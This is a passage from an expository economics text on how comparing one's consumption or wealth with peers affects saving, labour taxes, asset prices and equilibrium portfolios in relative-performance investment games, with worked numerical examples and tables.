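With γ = 6, β = 0.99 and consumption growth like that of the United States, the model without comparison gives a return of 9.5% on bills and 10.3% on stocks. At λ = 1 the returns are 2.1% and 6.7%, much closer to the historical ones. With comparison, households expect a higher standard next year and save to meet it, which lowers the interest rate. They save most after a year of fast growth, so stock prices rise in good years and fall in bad ones. This makes stocks riskier, so investors require a larger premium over bills to hold them. However, the model's interest rate varies too much, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, roughly three times the historical figure.

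Jordi Galí (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses: Consumption Externalities, Portfolio Choice, and Asset Prices*, replaced last year's average with the current one. In the notation used here, the utility function is

c^(1−γ) × c̄^(λγ) / (1 − γ)

An extra unit of consumption is then worth (c/c̄^λ)^(−γ) to the household. Since c equals c̄ in equilibrium, this becomes c^(−γ(1−λ)), the same as for a household that makes no comparison and has risk aversion γ(1 − λ). Asset prices are therefore the same as in an economy of such households. With γ = 6 and λ = 1/2, investors price stocks as if their risk aversion were 3.

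Keeping up therefore makes the equity premium harder to explain. A fall in the stock market hurts a household less when its neighbours lose money too, so it requires a smaller reward for holding stocks. To raise the premium, λ would have to be negative, which means running away from the Joneses. Because of the equivalence, nobody can tell from asset prices alone whether investors compare themselves with others or are less averse to risk.

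This preference for shared risk can be strong under Ljungqvist and Uhlig's additive comparison. Suppose γ = 2 and a household's consumption varies with a standard deviation of 10%. Without comparison, the household would give up about 1% of its average consumption to remove the risk. At λ = 1/2, it would give up 2% if its neighbours' consumption varied independently of its own, and nothing if theirs rose and fell with its own. At λ = 0.8 with shared risk, it would need compensation of 3% of its average consumption to accept a steady level while its neighbours' consumption still fluctuated.

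John Campbell and John Cochrane (1999) returned to past consumption in *By Force of Habit*. Their utility function is

(c_t − x_t)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x_t is a standard that adjusts slowly to what others have consumed. This is an external habit. A household's aversion to small risks in its own consumption is γ divided by the share of consumption that lies above the standard. Campbell and Cochrane set γ = 2 and let this share be 5.7% in normal times, which gives a risk aversion of 35. If consumption falls by 2% before the standard adjusts, the household loses about a third of its margin, and its risk aversion rises to 53. Investors therefore demand a much higher return on stocks in a recession, and stock prices fall.

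With only random variation in consumption growth, the model reproduced the equity premium, the long swings in stock prices relative to dividends and the greater volatility of prices in recessions. Campbell and Cochrane also avoided the unstable interest rate in Abel's model. In a recession, households want to borrow because they expect better times, but they also want to save because they fear further losses. Campbell and Cochrane chose the speed at which the standard adjusts so that these two motives cancel out, which keeps the interest rate constant.

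These preferences have odd consequences outside the stock market. *Catching up with the Keynesians*, an earlier version of the tax paper by Ljungqvist and Uhlig, used parameter values from Campbell and Cochrane and arrived at labour taxes of around 50%. *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation* (2009), also by Ljungqvist and Uhlig, calculated that if a government made people with these preferences cut their consumption by 10% for one month a year, they would gain as much as from a permanent rise of nearly 16% in consumption. They would gain because the month of lower consumption would reduce the standard by which they judged the rest of the year.

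### Does comparison always distort choices?

A common objection is that the conclusions depend on the utility function, which economists can choose freely. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) show how much this choice matters in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*. They start with households that cannot change their working hours and only decide how much to save. Spending more today improves a household's standing now but worsens it later, when it will have less to spend. If an extra unit of others' consumption always lowers a household's utility by the same fraction of what an extra unit of its own consumption adds, the two effects cancel, and households save exactly as much as a planner would want. The function ln(c − λc̄) meets this condition, with λ as the fraction. These preferences double working hours in the example above, but they would not distort saving if hours were fixed.

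When hours can vary, the result depends on whether people also compare their leisure. Suppose people find long hours easier to bear when others work long hours too, so that the burden of working is h − μh̄, where h̄ is average hours and μ is a weight like λ. A planner would then choose c = w/(1 − μ), while households still choose w/(1 − λ). If both weights are 0.5, households work 2,000 hours, which is also best for society. If λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, households work 1,250 hours when 2,000 would be better, and a tax on earnings would do harm.

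Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2015) reply in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption* that people can compare only what they see. They cite an estimate that visible goods such as cars, clothing and jewellery make up 12% of American household spending. They prove that when some goods are visible and others are not, the market outcome is not the best one under any utility function that meets their standard conditions, even if hours are fixed. For example, suppose a household divides $100 between a visible good c and a hidden good x, with utility ln(c − c̄/2) + ln x, where c̄ is average spending on the visible good. In equilibrium it spends $67 on the visible good and $33 on the hidden one, while a planner would spend $50 on each. Their result leaves little room for Arrow and Dasgupta's exception in practice, although the size of the distortion depends on the utility function.

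Measurement can narrow the choice of function. Yamada, Sato and Nakamoto used choice experiments to estimate its shape and found that their Japanese respondents were jealous on average, though individuals differed. These differences matter because most of these models assume that everyone wants to keep up. Barnett and colleagues instead let households decide whether to try. In their model, people get extra utility only if they consume more than the average. Those with high earning ability work long hours to stay above it, while the others give up trying and enjoy more leisure. Greater inequality can raise average hours by leading more people to try to keep up, which Barnett and colleagues suggest may partly explain why Americans work more than Europeans.

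### Telling comparison from habit

A household's consumption may also depend on its own past consumption. In a model with identical households, each one's consumption last year equals the average last year, so total consumption fits either explanation. Abel's utility function allows any mixture of the two. Ljungqvist and Uhlig accept that the distinction may make little difference to asset prices, but it makes a large difference to policy. A household with a habit takes into account, even without a tax, that spending more this year will make it harder to please next year. With λ = 0.5, the best tax is zero if the standard is the household's own past consumption and 48.5% if it is the neighbours' past consumption.

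Only data on individual households can separate habit from comparison with neighbours, and even there a local boom can raise everyone's spending without any comparison. Studies of people who live next door to lottery winners avoid this problem, since the neighbours' own incomes do not change. The evidence for habit is not secure either. Arrow and Dasgupta cite Karen Dynan (2000), who found no sign of habit in American families' yearly food spending.

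## Investors who subtract the average wealth of their peers

In the earlier example of work and consumption, each household consumed w + λc̄, the amount it would consume without comparison plus λ times its neighbours' average. Investors with exponential utility who subtract their peers' average wealth from their own follow the same rule when they choose how much money to put at risk. When they all trade the same stock, each holds its Merton portfolio plus λ times the average holding. The rule comes from a game that Espinosa and Touzi introduced and Lacker and Zariphopoulou developed in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*.

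### The market and the objective

The game has n investors who trade until a fixed date T. Cash pays no interest. In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's version, investor i can hold cash and one stock, whose return over a short time dt is

μ_i dt + ν_i dW_i + σ_i dB

Here μ_i is the average return per year. B is common noise, random shocks that hit every stock together, and W_i is individual noise, which hits only this stock. The yearly variance of the return is σ_i² + ν_i². Trades do not move prices, so all the investors can buy more stock at the going price from people outside the game.

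Investor i chooses how much money, π_i, to hold in the stock to maximise the expected value of −exp(−(X_i − λ_iX̄)/δ_i). X_i is investor i's wealth at date T, and X̄ is the average wealth of all n investors, including i. The risk tolerance δ_i and the comparison weight λ_i can differ between investors.

If μ, ν and σ are constant and everyone keeps a constant amount of money in stock, X_i − λ_iX̄ has a normal distribution. Maximising expected exponential utility then means maximising the mean minus 1/(2δ_i) times the variance. Both the mean and the variance grow in proportion to time, so the best amount to hold does not depend on the investor's horizon. Keeping that amount constant requires selling stock after the price rises and buying after it falls.

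### The equilibrium with one shared stock

Let everyone trade the same stock, with average return μ and variance σ². When the stock falls by 1%, investor i loses 1% of π_i, but the amount it subtracts also falls, by λ_i times 1% of the average holding π̄. Its relative wealth therefore behaves like a holding of π_i − λ_iπ̄, and each year it maximises

(π_i − λ_iπ̄)μ − (π_i − λ_iπ̄)²σ²/(2δ_i)

Hold the other investors' choices fixed. This expression is largest when π_i − λ_iπ̄ equals δ_iμ/σ², the Merton portfolio. The best response is therefore

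π_i = δ_iμ/σ² + λ_iπ̄

Averaging both sides over all investors gives π̄ = δ̄μ/σ² + λ̄π̄, where δ̄ and λ̄ are the average risk tolerance and the average comparison weight. Solving for the average holding gives

π̄ = δ̄/(1 − λ̄) × μ/σ²

and putting this back into the best response gives the equilibrium:

π_i = (δ_i + λ_iδ̄/(1 − λ̄)) × μ/σ²

This is the Merton portfolio of an investor whose risk tolerance is the bracketed expression instead of δ_i. When μ = σ = 1, the holding equals that expression. An investor with a risk tolerance of 5, in a population where the average is 6, then holds 5 without comparison. The holding rises to 5 + 0.5 × 6/0.5 = 11 if everyone has a comparison weight of 0.5, and to 5 + 0.9 × 6/0.1 = 59 if everyone's weight is 0.9.

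The formula also allows the investor's own weight to differ from the average. The table gives the same investor's holding in a large population.

| Investor's own weight | Average weight 0 | Average weight 0.5 | Average weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 59 |

An investor who puts a weight of 0.5 on peers' average wealth, when the peers' own weights average 0.9, holds more than twice as much of the risky asset as an investor with a weight of 0.9 whose peers average 0.5. The peers' weights affect an investor's holding unless the investor's own weight is zero.

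An outsider cannot tell from holdings alone whether investors compare their wealth with that of their peers, just as one cannot tell from asset prices in Galí's model. The holding of 11 could also come from an investor who has a risk tolerance of 11 and makes no comparison.

### How the feedback builds up

If all investors are alike, the equilibrium holding is the Merton portfolio multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). For example, investors with δ = 6 and λ = 0.5, again with μ = σ = 1, have Merton portfolios of 6. Each wants to hold 6 plus half the average holding. If they all start at 6, they move to 9, then 10.5, then 11.25, and their holdings converge to 12. The multiplier is the sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) for any λ below 1. At λ = 1 the sum has no limit, and there is no such equilibrium.

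The rounds only explain the size of the multiplier. In a Nash equilibrium, investors foresee one another's holdings and choose 12 from the start. If real investors did adjust in rounds, a strong comparison would take many rounds to have its full effect. At λ = 0.9, holdings would rise from 6 towards 60 but reach only about 41 after ten rounds.

The average holding is also very sensitive to λ when λ is large. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases it from 12 to 13.3, while raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 60 to 120. Predicting holdings in a strongly competitive group would therefore require a very precise estimate of λ.

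A large holding feels no riskier to these investors than a smaller one would without comparison, because their peers hold the same stock. The stock from the earlier example returns 5% a year more than cash with a standard deviation of 20%, and investors with δ = $4,000 each hold $5,000 of it without comparison and $50,000 at λ = 0.9. If the stock falls by 20%, each investor loses $1,000 without comparison and $10,000 at λ = 0.9. But in the second case the average investor also loses $10,000, so relative wealth X − λX̄ falls by only 10,000 − 9,000 = $1,000, the same as without comparison.

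Espinosa and Touzi use a shortcut for the case where all investors are alike. X̄ then equals X in equilibrium, so the objective X − λX̄ becomes (1 − λ)X. Exponential utility of (1 − λ)X with risk tolerance δ is the same as exponential utility of X with risk tolerance δ/(1 − λ), so the comparison with peers multiplies risk tolerance by 1/(1 − λ).

### Copying the peers and investing the rest

*Nash Equilibria for Relative Investors via No-Arbitrage Arguments* (Bäuerle and Göll, 2021) reaches the equilibrium another way, without relying on exponential utility. It treats λ times the peers' average wealth as a debt the investor owes at date T. If everyone trades the same assets, the investor can cover this debt by copying λ times the peers' average portfolio. The copy costs λ times the peers' average starting wealth, however they invest it. The investor then invests the remaining capital as if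 there were no peers.

Each investor's best response is again the solo portfolio plus λ times the peers' average, and averaging these responses across investors gives the equilibrium, as before. The argument works for almost any increasing utility function and for stock prices that jump. It also shows that the equilibrium is unique whenever each investor's solo problem has a single solution, which partly answers a question Lacker and Zariphopoulou left open.

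Some utility functions require relative wealth, which is the investor's own wealth minus λ times the peers' average, to stay positive. An investor with such a function must start with more than λ times the peers' average, because otherwise it cannot afford to replicate that multiple of their wealth and have money left over. If it has $100,000 and its peers have $300,000 each, λ has to be below 1/3. This limit does not apply to exponential utility, which allows relative wealth to be negative.

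Bäuerle and Göll's method also shows how much the multiplier depends on exponential utility. Suppose investors have power utility with δ = 0.4 and would each hold half of their wealth in the stock if they made no comparison. Each starts with $100,000, and λ = 0.5. An investor spends $50,000 on copying half of the average portfolio and puts half of the remaining $50,000 into the stock. The copy also contains half as much stock as a peer holds, so each investor's total stock holding is π = 25,000 + π/2. This gives π = $50,000, the same as without comparison.

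Comparison raises these investors' holdings through the copied portfolio, but it also leaves them less capital to invest for themselves, and the two effects cancel. They cancel even when investors have unequal wealth and different comparison weights, as long as they all have the same δ and can afford the copy. Under exponential utility, the amount at risk does not depend on capital, so nothing offsets the copying. The multiplier 1/(1 − λ) therefore applies to investors who subtract the average and whose appetite for risk, measured in money, does not depend on their wealth.

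### Whether the average includes the investor

Converting a weight between the two kinds of average, as in the earlier example of two agents, also changes the risk tolerance. Separating investor i from the others turns the objective with the inclusive average into

X_i − λX̄ = (1 − λ/n) × (X_i − λ′X̄′), with λ′ = λ(n − 1)/(n − λ)

where X̄′ is the average of the other n − 1 investors. The factor in front acts on risk tolerance, because dividing (1 − λ/n) by δ is the same as dividing 1 by nδ/(n − λ). A weight λ and risk tolerance δ with the inclusive average are therefore equivalent to a weight λ′ and a risk tolerance of nδ/(n − λ) with the average of the others. In the example of two agents, where a weight of 1/2 became 1/3, the risk tolerance rises by a third. For 100 investors with λ = 1/2 it rises by only 0.5%.

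Conversely, if an investor has weight λ′ and risk tolerance δ′ when the average excludes them, the equivalent weight when it includes them is nλ′/(n − 1 + λ′), and the equivalent risk tolerance is (n − 1)δ′/(n − 1 + λ′).

If all investors are alike and trade the same stock, the multiplier is 1/(1 − λ) for a group of any size, whether or not the average includes the investor's own wealth. Skipping the conversion between the two conventions doesn't change this result, because the lower weight and higher risk tolerance cancel. If investors differ, the two conventions give slightly different holdings. For example, two investors with risk tolerances of 5 and 7, λ = 1/2 and μ = σ = 1 hold 11 and 13 when the average includes both of them, but 11.33 and 12.67 when each looks only at the other.

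Bäuerle and Göll add up the wealth of the other n − 1 investors but divide by n, which weakens the comparison in small groups. With λ = 1/2, their multiplier is 1.33 for two identical investors and 1.98 for 100.

### Separate stocks and shared risk

So far everyone has held the same stock. Now give each investor a different one, with the same μ, σ and ν for all, and make the population large. The individual shocks to the peers' wealth then average out, and their average moves only with the common noise. Investor i can offset that movement by holding more of its own stock, but its own stock also brings individual noise, which offsets nothing. The best response becomes

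π_i = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + λ × σ²/(σ² + ν²) × π̄

The fraction σ²/(σ² + ν²) is the correlation between the returns of any two stocks. Espinosa and Touzi write this correlation as ρ². The covariance matrix in their example is a common variance multiplied by a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ρ² everywhere else, so ρ² is itself the correlation between two stocks. The unsquared ρ is the correlation of each stock with the common shocks. Setting π_i = π̄ gives the equilibrium:

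π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) × 1/(1 − λρ²)

The table shows the multiplier.

| Correlation between two stocks, ρ² | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

For stocks with a correlation of 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.33. A reader who mistook ρ for the correlation and squared it again would get 1.14.

When the stocks are independent, comparison has no effect, however strong it is. The peers' average wealth is then practically a known number, and subtracting a known number does not change the choice of an investor with exponential utility. Even moderate individual noise greatly weakens the effect of comparison. At λ = 0.9, lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.75 cuts the multiplier from 10 to about 3.

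Shared risk can also lead an investor to buy a stock with an average return of zero. Suppose the peers hold 12 each on average, λ = 0.5, ρ² = 0.5, and the investor's stock has the same risks as theirs. The investor would hold none of it without comparison, but holds 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3 in this game because the stock tends to rise when the peers get richer.

Du and colleagues fill in the cases between one shared stock and a separate stock for everybody. They assign investors to groups, and each group trades its own stock. If there are K groups of equal size and all investors are alike, their formula reduces to the Merton portfolio multiplied by

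1/(1 − λ(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/K))

The expression next to λ is the average correlation between an investor's stock and the stocks of the whole population. It equals 1 when there is one group (K = 1) and approaches ρ² as the number of groups grows. If λ = 0.5 and two groups trade independent stocks, each investor holds 1.33 times their Merton portfolio, because half of the population shares their risk. With ten such groups, the multiplier is 1.05.

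Du and colleagues also let investors consume during the investment period and compare their consumption with the average. The multiplier stays the same, but every holding is 1 + T − t times as large, where T − t is the number of years left. Nine years before the end, investors hold ten times as much stock as they do at the end because they can spread a loss over nine more years of consumption.

An investor who can hold both a stock that everyone trades and an independent stock of its own shifts towards the shared one. Suppose it would put 5 into each if it ignored its peers' wealth. At λ = 0.5, in a large population of such investors, the shared holding rises to 10 and the individual holding stays at 5, so the individual stock falls from half of the risky portfolio to a third. In *Fund Managers' Competition for Investment Flows Based on Relative Performance*, Wang and Ye (2023) find a stronger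 shift among mutual funds that compete for clients' money on their returns relative to the average. These funds generally invest less in their individual assets to make their relative performance less risky.

### Limits on what each investor may trade

Investors may be limited to trading only their own stock, banned from short selling, or subject to a cap on the size of a holding. Frei and dos Reis show how such limits affect an investor's choice when average returns and volatilities are known functions of time. The investor first works out what it would hold without the limit, which is its Merton portfolio plus λ times its peers' average portfolio. It then chooses the permitted portfolio closest to that target, a step called projection.

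The step follows from completing the square. For one shared stock, the yearly objective can be rewritten as

δμ²/(2σ²) − (σ²/2δ) × (π − λπ̄ − δμ/σ²)²

Only the squared term depends on π, so the investor wants π as close as possible to δμ/σ² + λπ̄. With several stocks, the distance between two portfolios is the standard deviation of the difference between their returns. If an investor's stock and a peer's stock are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.5, the best substitute by this measure for $100 of the peer's stock is $50 of the investor's own. This is why ρ² multiplies λ when investors trade separate stocks.

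A limit on some investors' holdings also changes what the others hold. Take a large population with δ = 6, λ = 0.5 and μ = σ = 1, in which everybody holds 12 of a shared stock. Suppose a regulator caps the holdings of half of the investors at 8. Each of the others wants to hold 6 + 0.5π̄, where π̄ is the average holding of all investors. The average is then π̄ = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (6 + 0.5π̄), which gives π̄ = 9.33. The uncapped investors therefore cut their holdings from 12 to 10.67.

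In another example of Espinosa and Touzi, there are N investors and N independent stocks, and each investor may trade every stock except one, as if it worked for that company. The multiplier is

1/(1 − λ + λ/(N − 1))

At λ = 0.5 this is 1.33 for three investors and 1.82 for eleven, and it approaches 2 as N grows. The stocks are as independent as in the case where comparison has no effect, but here almost every investor can buy each of them. The effect of comparison therefore depends on whether investors hold the same risks, which they can do by holding either the same stocks or correlated ones.

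Espinosa and Touzi's general formula for large populations covers the case where stocks are independent and investors differ only in which ones they may trade. Investors with access to a stock open to a fraction s of the population hold 1/(1 − λs) times the Merton amount of it. At λ = 0.9, they hold ten times the Merton amount of a stock open to everyone, 1.82 times the amount of one open to half the population, and 1.10 times the amount of one open to a tenth. Comparison thus increases investment most in the most widely available stocks.

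In slides from a 2010 talk, Espinosa and Touzi showed that both the expected growth and the volatility of average wealth rise with λ, and concluded that comparison "encourages financial bubbles". Their model supports the finding about risk but not the conclusion about bubbles, because a bubble is a rise in prices and prices in this game do not respond to what the investors buy.

The projection formula needs strong assumptions when investors face different trading limits. *Mean Field Portfolio Games* (2021) notes that Espinosa and Touzi proved their result for such investors under exponential utility, with non-random average returns and volatilities. Liang, Zhang and Zhuang (2024), in *Constrained portfolio game with heterogeneous agents*, allow random returns and volatilities for investors with power utility who compare themselves more closely with some peers than with others. They prove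 that an equilibrium exists in an infinite population with trading limits and common noise, but for a finite group they have to leave out the common noise. Frei and dos Reis found that the game can have no equilibrium when investors with exponential utility face different limits and market conditions vary randomly.

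## Investors who divide by the average wealth of their peers

*Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* also covers investors with power utility, who divide their final wealth X by X̄^λ instead of subtracting λX̄ from it. Here X̄ is the geometric mean of everyone's final wealth, including the investor's own.

### Comparing returns instead of sums of money

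An investor's final wealth is starting wealth times a growth factor, so the investors' starting wealth only multiplies the ratio X/X̄^λ by a constant. Under power utility, a constant multiplier does not change which portfolio is best. Investors in this game therefore compare returns, and the size of a fund does not affect which portfolio it chooses.

The geometric mean gives each peer's return the same weight. Suppose one peer has $100,000 and another has $900,000. Their arithmetic mean rises by 10% if the poorer one's wealth doubles and by 90% if the richer one's does. The geometric mean rises by 41% in both cases. Lacker and Soret (2019) point out in *Many-Player Games of Optimal Consumption and Investment under Relative Performance Criteria* that the geometric mean also keeps the mathematics manageable. If each investor's wealth grows randomly at a constant average rate and volatility,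 the geometric mean does too, unlike the arithmetic mean.

### The equilibrium with one shared stock

Let π be the fraction of wealth an investor keeps in a stock with average return μ and variance σ². The logarithm of wealth then grows by πμ − π²σ²/2 a year on average. The second term is the cost of volatility: a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves an investor 4% poorer. When the stock moves by 1%, the logarithm of X/X̄^λ moves by about (π − λπ̄)%, where π̄ is the average fraction that the investors hold. In a large group, maximising expected power utility amounts to maximising

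πμ − π²σ²/2 − (γ − 1)(π − λπ̄)²σ²/2

where γ = 1/δ is risk aversion. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

π_i = δ_iμ/σ² + λ_i(1 − δ_i)π̄

When investors subtracted their peers' average wealth and had exponential utility, the last term was λ_iπ̄. Here that term has an extra factor, 1 − δ_i, which is positive for investors with δ_i below 1 and negative for those with δ_i above 1.

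Averaging over all investors and solving for π̄, as before, gives the equilibrium of Lacker and Zariphopoulou:

π_i = (δ_i + λ_i(1 − δ_i) × δ̄/(1 + κ)) × μ/σ²

where δ̄ is the average risk tolerance and κ is the average of λ(δ − 1) across investors. The formula holds for a group of any size, and this is the only equilibrium in which everyone keeps a constant fraction in the stock. For identical investors it reduces to

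π = δ/(1 + λ(δ − 1)) × μ/σ²

The table applies it to the stock from the earlier examples, which returns 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. Investors who hold more than 100% of their wealth in the stock borrow to do so.

| Risk tolerance δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 42% | 89% | 125% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 83% | 114% | 125% |
| 1 | 125% | 125% | 125% | 125% |
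| 2 | 250% | 167% | 132% | 125% |

At λ = 0.5, investors with δ = 0.5 take a third more risk than they would without comparison, and those with δ = 2 take a third less. Investors with δ = 1, who have logarithmic utility, ignore their peers. At λ = 1, everyone holds the logarithmic investor's portfolio.

These investors behave like solo investors with a risk aversion of (1 − λ)γ + λ, a weighted average of their own risk aversion and 1. With γ = 5 and λ = 0.5, for example, they invest as if their risk aversion were 3. This follows from the shortcut of Espinosa and Touzi. When everyone is alike, X̄ equals X, so the ratio X/X̄^λ becomes X^(1−λ), and power utility of X^(1−λ) has risk aversion (1 − λ)γ + λ.

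If investors trade separate stocks with a correlation of ρ², the comparison again matters less. In a large population of identical investors, the Merton portfolio is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ(δ − 1)ρ²). With ρ² = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, investors with δ = 0.5 take 14% more risk instead of 33% more, and those with δ = 2 take 20% less instead of 33% less.

### Why the effect changes sign

The peers own the same stock, so they are rich when it has done well. By the cross-derivative test, investors with γ above 1 value another dollar more when their peers are rich, so they hold more of the stock than they would without the comparison. Investors with γ below 1 value that dollar less, so they hold less of the stock.

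Most estimates of γ are above 1, as Harbaugh noted, so a ratio comparison should usually lead investors to take more risk. Power utility alone does not produce this result. Bäuerle and Göll's method showed that when investors with the same power utility subtract their peers' wealth, the comparison does not change their total stock holdings.

Holdings also stay finite at λ = 1, where they grew without limit under subtraction. An investor who subtracts values a dollar gained on the peers equally in good and bad years, and so always wants to hold somewhat more stock than they do. An investor who divides measures each gain or loss relative to the peers' wealth at the time. Extra stock makes money when the peers are rich, so the gain is relatively small, and loses money when they are poor, so the loss is relatively large. For each percentage point of extra stock, the expected gain in X/X̄ is proportional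 to μ − π̄σ². This is zero when the peers hold μ/σ², the logarithmic investor's portfolio, and no investor then wants to hold more stock than the peers.

The same limit follows from the best response. If the peers raise their holdings by ten percentage points, an investor with δ = 0.5 and λ = 1 adds only five. Successive rounds of adjustment therefore converge to twice the Merton portfolio, the last value in the table's second row.

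### When more tolerant investors take less risk

A more risk-tolerant investor can hold less stock than a less tolerant one if their comparison weights differ. Suppose half of the investors have δ = 0.5 and make no comparison, and the other half have δ = 0.4 and λ = 0.9. With the same stock as before, the first half hold 63% of their wealth in it and the second half hold 92%. Inferring these investors' risk tolerance from their stock holdings would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order.

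The order can also reverse among investors with the same comparison weight as one another, provided that others in the population have different weights. Lacker and Soret define a critical weight, λ* = (1 + κ)/δ̄, and write the equilibrium as the Merton portfolio of an investor with an effective risk tolerance of

(1 − λ_i/λ*)δ_i + λ_i/λ*

For an investor whose weight is above λ*, the coefficient of δ_i is negative, so a higher risk tolerance leads to a smaller holding.

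If half of the investors in a large population have δ = 2 and λ = 0, and the other half have δ = 3 and λ = 1, then κ = 1, δ̄ = 2.5 and λ* = 0.8. The table shows what a single investor in this population would hold, as a multiple of μ/σ².

| Investor's risk tolerance δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.25 | −0.5 |

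In the last column, holdings fall as risk tolerance rises. The investor with δ = 7 sells the stock short, although the stock returns more than cash on average. A short position makes money when the stock falls and the peers are poor, which is when this investor can most easily get ahead of them.

If everyone has the same weight λ, the critical weight λ* equals λ + (1 − λ)/δ̄, which is never below λ. More tolerant investors therefore always hold at least as much as less tolerant ones. This depends on including the investor's own wealth in the average. If two managers with λ = 0.5 each compare themselves only with the other, and their risk tolerances are 4 and 6, the less tolerant manager holds 1.82 times μ/σ² and the more tolerant one holds 1.45 times. These tolerances correspond to risk aversions of 1/4 and 1/6, far below most estimates. When nobody's δ exceeds 1, λ* is at least 1, so investors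 with equal weights keep their usual order. The reversal in the first example, where a less tolerant investor compares more strongly, requires no unusual attitudes to risk.

### Comparing spending as well as final wealth

The investors described so far care only about wealth at date T. Lacker and Soret let them also spend before then and compare their spending. At each moment, an investor gets power utility from their own spending divided by the λ-th power of the geometric mean of everyone's spending. At date T, the investor gets utility from relative wealth as before. The same λ and δ apply to both comparisons, and a separate parameter sets the importance of final wealth.

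Letting investors spend does not change their portfolios. Paul Samuelson had found the same result for a single investor with power utility. The share of wealth each investor spends depends only on the date.

When identical investors share one stock, each spends like a solo investor with the risk tolerance δ/(1 + λ(δ − 1)), which sets their portfolio too. Call this number d. If final wealth counts as much as one year of spending, the share of wealth they spend per year, with s years left, is

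c = 1/(1/β + (1 − 1/β)e^(−βs)), where β = d(1 − d)μ²/(2σ²)

When d = 1, the share is 1/(s + 1). The table gives the yearly spending rate 20 years before the end, for the same stock as before.

| Risk tolerance δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.02% | 5.12% | 5.16% | 4.76% |
| 0.5 | 5.16% | 5.12% | 5.02% | 4.76% |
| 2 | 2.31% | 4.10% | 4.51% | 4.76% |

A stock with a good return makes investors richer, which encourages them to spend now, but it also rewards them for waiting. The first effect is stronger than the second when d is below 1 and weaker when d is above 1. Comparison moves d towards 1, where the two effects cancel and investors spend 1/21 of their wealth per year at this date. Investors with δ = 2 therefore spend more as λ rises. Those with δ = 0.5 spend less, and those with δ = 0.2 first spend slightly more and then less. The differences are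 small for the two cautious groups, at most about $400 a year on $100,000 of wealth.

In a mixed population, an investor whose weight is above λ* behaves like a solo investor on the other side of δ = 1. In the earlier example, the investor with δ = 3 and λ = 1 invests and spends like a solo investor with δ = 0.5. Lacker and Soret suggest that investors act more cautiously to offset the risk that competition itself creates. That fits investors with δ above 1, but those with δ below 1 respond to competition by taking more risk.

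Lacker and Soret also find that investors with intermediate risk tolerance may reduce the share of their wealth they spend over time, while those with lower or higher tolerance increase it. When final wealth counts as much as one year of spending, the share can fall only if the stock's average yearly return is more than 2.8 times its standard deviation. This ratio is 5 in their illustrations but 0.25 for the stock in the table. With ordinary stocks, the share falls only if investors care much more about their final wealth.

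### Separating risk from the timing of spending

Power utility uses one number to set both an investor's risk aversion, γ, and their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. The elasticity measures how willingly they shift spending between dates when the reward for waiting changes. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 must have an elasticity of 1/2. Economists who study asset prices often assume that ψ is above 1. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin devised a utility function that lets γ and ψ vary separately, and *Optimal Consumption and Investment under Relative Performance Criteria with Epstein-Zin Utility* (Dianetti, Riedel and Stanca, 2024) applies it to the ratio game.

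The portfolios stay the same because they depend on risk aversion and not on ψ. The change of sign at γ = 1 and the possible reversal of risk-taking order therefore do not come from tying ψ to risk aversion.

Spending does change. When identical investors share one stock and the horizon is long, the formula of Dianetti and colleagues reduces to a yearly spending rate of

ηp + (1 − p)μ²/(2gσ²)

where η is the rate at which investors discount the future, g = (1 − λ)γ + λ and p = ψ/(1 + λ(ψ − 1)). Comparison thus pulls the elasticity towards 1 in the same way as it pulls risk tolerance.

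For γ = 2, η = 2% and the same stock, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases annual spending from 1.78% to 2.03% of wealth if ψ = 0.5, as power utility requires, but reduces it from 2.22% to 1.98% if ψ = 1.5. Predicting whether competition makes investors spend more or less therefore requires knowing ψ, an elasticity that cannot be inferred from their portfolios. In the illustration by Dianetti and colleagues, the share of wealth spent also rises over time when ψ is below 1 and falls when ψ is above 1.

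Dianetti and colleagues proved that their equilibrium is the only one in which investors hold a constant fraction of their wealth in stock and fix their spending plan in advance. Fu and Horst (2025), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Epstein-Zin Preferences*, showed that in a very large population it is also the only equilibrium with bounded portfolios when ψ and γψ are both at least 1 or both at most 1. They also let average returns and volatilities change over time in a known way, in which case investors apply the same portfolio formula at each date with that date's values.

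The two models differ in whether the average includes the investor's own result. Dianetti and colleagues include it, so comparison has a small effect in a finite group even when all the stocks are independent. With ten identical investors, γ = 2 and λ = 0.5, each holds 2.6% more than the Merton portfolio. This effect disappears in Fu and Horst's model, which leaves the investor's own result out. Under power utility, adjusting λ and γ converts one version into the other. Fu and Horst argue that this adjustment has no economic justification under Epstein–Zin utility, where the two versions may be different games unless the population is very large.

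## When there is one equilibrium, none or many

When investors with exponential utility all trade one stock, each holds its Merton portfolio plus λ times the average holding. Averaging this rule over the group leaves a single equation for the average holding π̄:

π̄ = a + λ̄π̄

Here a is the average Merton portfolio and λ̄ is the average comparison weight. Each solution gives one equilibrium with constant holdings, because once π̄ is known, the rule determines what every investor holds.

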